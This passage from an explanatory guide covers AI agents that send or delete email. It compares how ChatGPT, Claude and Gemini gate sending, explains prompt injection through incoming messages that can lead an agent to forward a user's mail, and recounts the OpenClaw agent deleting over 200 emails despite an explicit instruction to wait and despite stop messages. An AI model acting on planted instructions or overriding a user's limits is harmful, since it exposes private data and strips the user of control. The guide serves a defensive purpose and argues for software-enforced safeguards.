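Browser agents in 2025 could send mail by clicking through a webmail page, but direct connections to the mailbox were more limited. From August 2025, ChatGPT could find Gmail messages, summarise threads and draft replies, according to iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT now connects to Gmail, Calendar and Contacts*. Claude could search and read emails, but Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* still said in December that it could not create or modify them.

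ChatGPT gained a send function in mid-2026. In July, Claude's standard connector could create drafts but not send them, a limitation Dash (2026) complained about in *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*. Anthropic added sending in August, with approval required by default. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*, published that month, said in its headline that Claude could send "without asking for permission", but this was optional.

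| Assistant | Default for sending in late 2026 | When an email might go out without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Runs low-risk actions without asking; sending may need approval or be refused | The user has chosen a broader permission, where OpenAI offers one |
| Claude, outside Auto mode | Asks before each send, reply or forward | The user has allowed the action in advance |
| Claude, in Auto mode | Can send without asking | An automated check finds no risk, and the user's organisation doesn't require approval |
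| Gemini Spark | Google designed it to ask first | The safeguard fails, which Google doesn't rule out |

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review. ChatGPT's approval card can include an "Always allow" button, but not for actions that need additional safety review. Gemini Spark is Google's agent for longer and recurring tasks. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

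Claude's default for sending email changed again in autumn 2026. In late October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* described approval before every send, reply and forward as the default. A month later, Anthropic had added an exception for Auto mode, which allows Claude to send email without the user's review, and warned that the automated check can miss risky actions. Less than a year earlier, Claude could not write emails. Anthropic had announced in October that Auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so many new users may not see a prompt unless they choose manual approval or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

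### Approving one reply

Suppose Maya Brandt sells office chairs and asks an agent to send a customer, Daniel Reyes, the quote they agreed, with the current price list. The agent reads the thread, writes a reply and calls the send tool. The scaffold holds the call and shows her this:

```
To:          daniel.reyes@harlow.example
Cc:          k.osei@brightseat.example
Attachment:  Price list 2026 INTERNAL.xlsx
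Subject:     Re: Quote for 40 chairs

Hi Daniel,

We can supply 40 chairs at £185 each, delivered by 14 March.
The price list is attached.

Best wishes,
Maya
```

If Maya reads it carefully, she can catch three mistakes. The agent has replied to everyone, including Brightseat, a competing supplier that Daniel had copied into an earlier message. The attachment is the internal price list, which includes what she pays for each chair. And she had promised delivery by 24 March.

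A summary such as "Reply to Daniel with the agreed quote and attach the price list" would hide all of this.

Even with the full message in front of her, Maya can't check the spreadsheet without opening it. Omissions are especially hard to spot. If Daniel also asked about the warranty, she would see no reminder of it on this screen. Displaying his email beside the reply would help.

Products differ in how much of an email they show the user before sending it. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a box that summarized the action and showed the exact email only if the reviewer clicked "Details", so a hurried user could approve a message without seeing it. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* describes a screen with the full text and a blank address box for the user to fill in. Typing the address is a strong safeguard,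 because neither a model error nor a planted instruction can then determine the recipient. An earlier product, Gemini Agent, had a "Confirm all" button that approved a list of tasks at once, which makes users less likely to read each one carefully.

Approval should also apply only to the message on the screen. The scaffold can store that message, send the stored copy, and request approval again if anything changes. Google's payment protocol has a similar rule, under which a new price invalidates a signed offer. If Maya approves a reply to Daniel before the model writes it, nobody has reviewed the email.

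### Instructions inside an incoming email

Email is an easy route for prompt injection, because the scaffold copies each message into the same prompt as the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and one message contains a planted instruction, the model receives that instruction along with the request.

If the agent can only read email, it might produce a misleading summary. If it can also send email, it might share information from Maya's other messages in an email she never asked for. Google gives a similar example on its help page for Gemini Spark, in which a malicious instruction gets the agent to send the user's emails to an outside service. Google adds that such instructions can be invisible to the user but visible to the agent.

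New features give strangers more ways to reach the model. In October 2026 Claude could see only an attachment's metadata, such as its name, but by late November it could open the file. This helps when the user wants a contract read, but the file may also contain planted text. ChatGPT can start a task when a Gmail message arrives, so a stranger may be able to start a run by emailing the user. The user can limit these tasks to certain senders or subjects, and OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that a task pauses if an action needs approval.

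Maya can stop the attack if she has to approve the exact message before it is sent, because she would see an email to someone she doesn't know. This works only if she reads it, and the Claude Code experiment described earlier suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them. A planted instruction might also slightly change a message she did request, such as by adding an address to the Cc line.

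Removing the send tool helps, but information can still leave the inbox. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its web searches. Carnegie Mellon University advises its ChatGPT users to turn on connections only when they need them for a task, and to switch off the automatic use of Gmail.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

An agent can also do serious damage in an inbox without an attacker. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email. It deleted more than 200 messages, although she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

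According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue's screenshots show her ordering the agent by instant message to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended its processes by hand. The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox.

The deletions very likely happened, since Yue described them publicly, with screenshots, even though the story embarrassed her. But the news coverage relies on her posts, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated.

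The cause is less certain. Yue blamed compaction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. She said the large inbox filled the model's context, so the software shortened the record and lost her instruction. Çıtak (2026) reports this as fact in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*.

Her explanation is plausible, since the agent failed only when she moved it to a larger inbox. But a model can also ignore an instruction that is still in its prompt. Settling the question would require a log of the text the model received just before the first deletion, and none seems to be public. The agent later admitted breaking the rule and apologised, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a convincing apology without any record of why it acted.

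### A rule in a prompt and a rule in software

If compaction did remove Yue's instruction, the scaffold could have kept it in context by repeating it in every prompt, but the model might still have disobeyed it. If each step is independent, a model that follows a rule 99.9% of the time at each step has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 steps.

A rule in the scaffold works differently:

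```
if the tool call is "send" or "delete":
    if the user has not approved this exact call:
        hold the call and ask
```

Code runs this test on every call, whatever the prompt contains. Even if the model lost Yue's instruction, it couldn't delete a message without her approval. Prompts are still the right place for preferences that code can't easily check, such as which newsletters a user finds boring.

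The same distinction applies to stopping an agent. Yue messaged the model from her phone to ask it to stop, whereas ending the processes stopped it whatever the model did. A button on her phone that ended the agent loop would also have worked. Even a cap of ten deletions per approval would have saved most of the emails.

Software rules protect a mailbox only on the routes they cover. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that if a user asks the agent to use Gmail in its browser, it may do so even when the Gmail connection is switched off. An agent can also act through filters. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists a tool that lets Claude create them, and a Gmail filter can keep archiving or deleting new messages long after the run ends. A developer who wants to hold every deletion for approval therefore has to hold new filters too, and keep the agent away from any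 browser or command line that can reach the mailbox.
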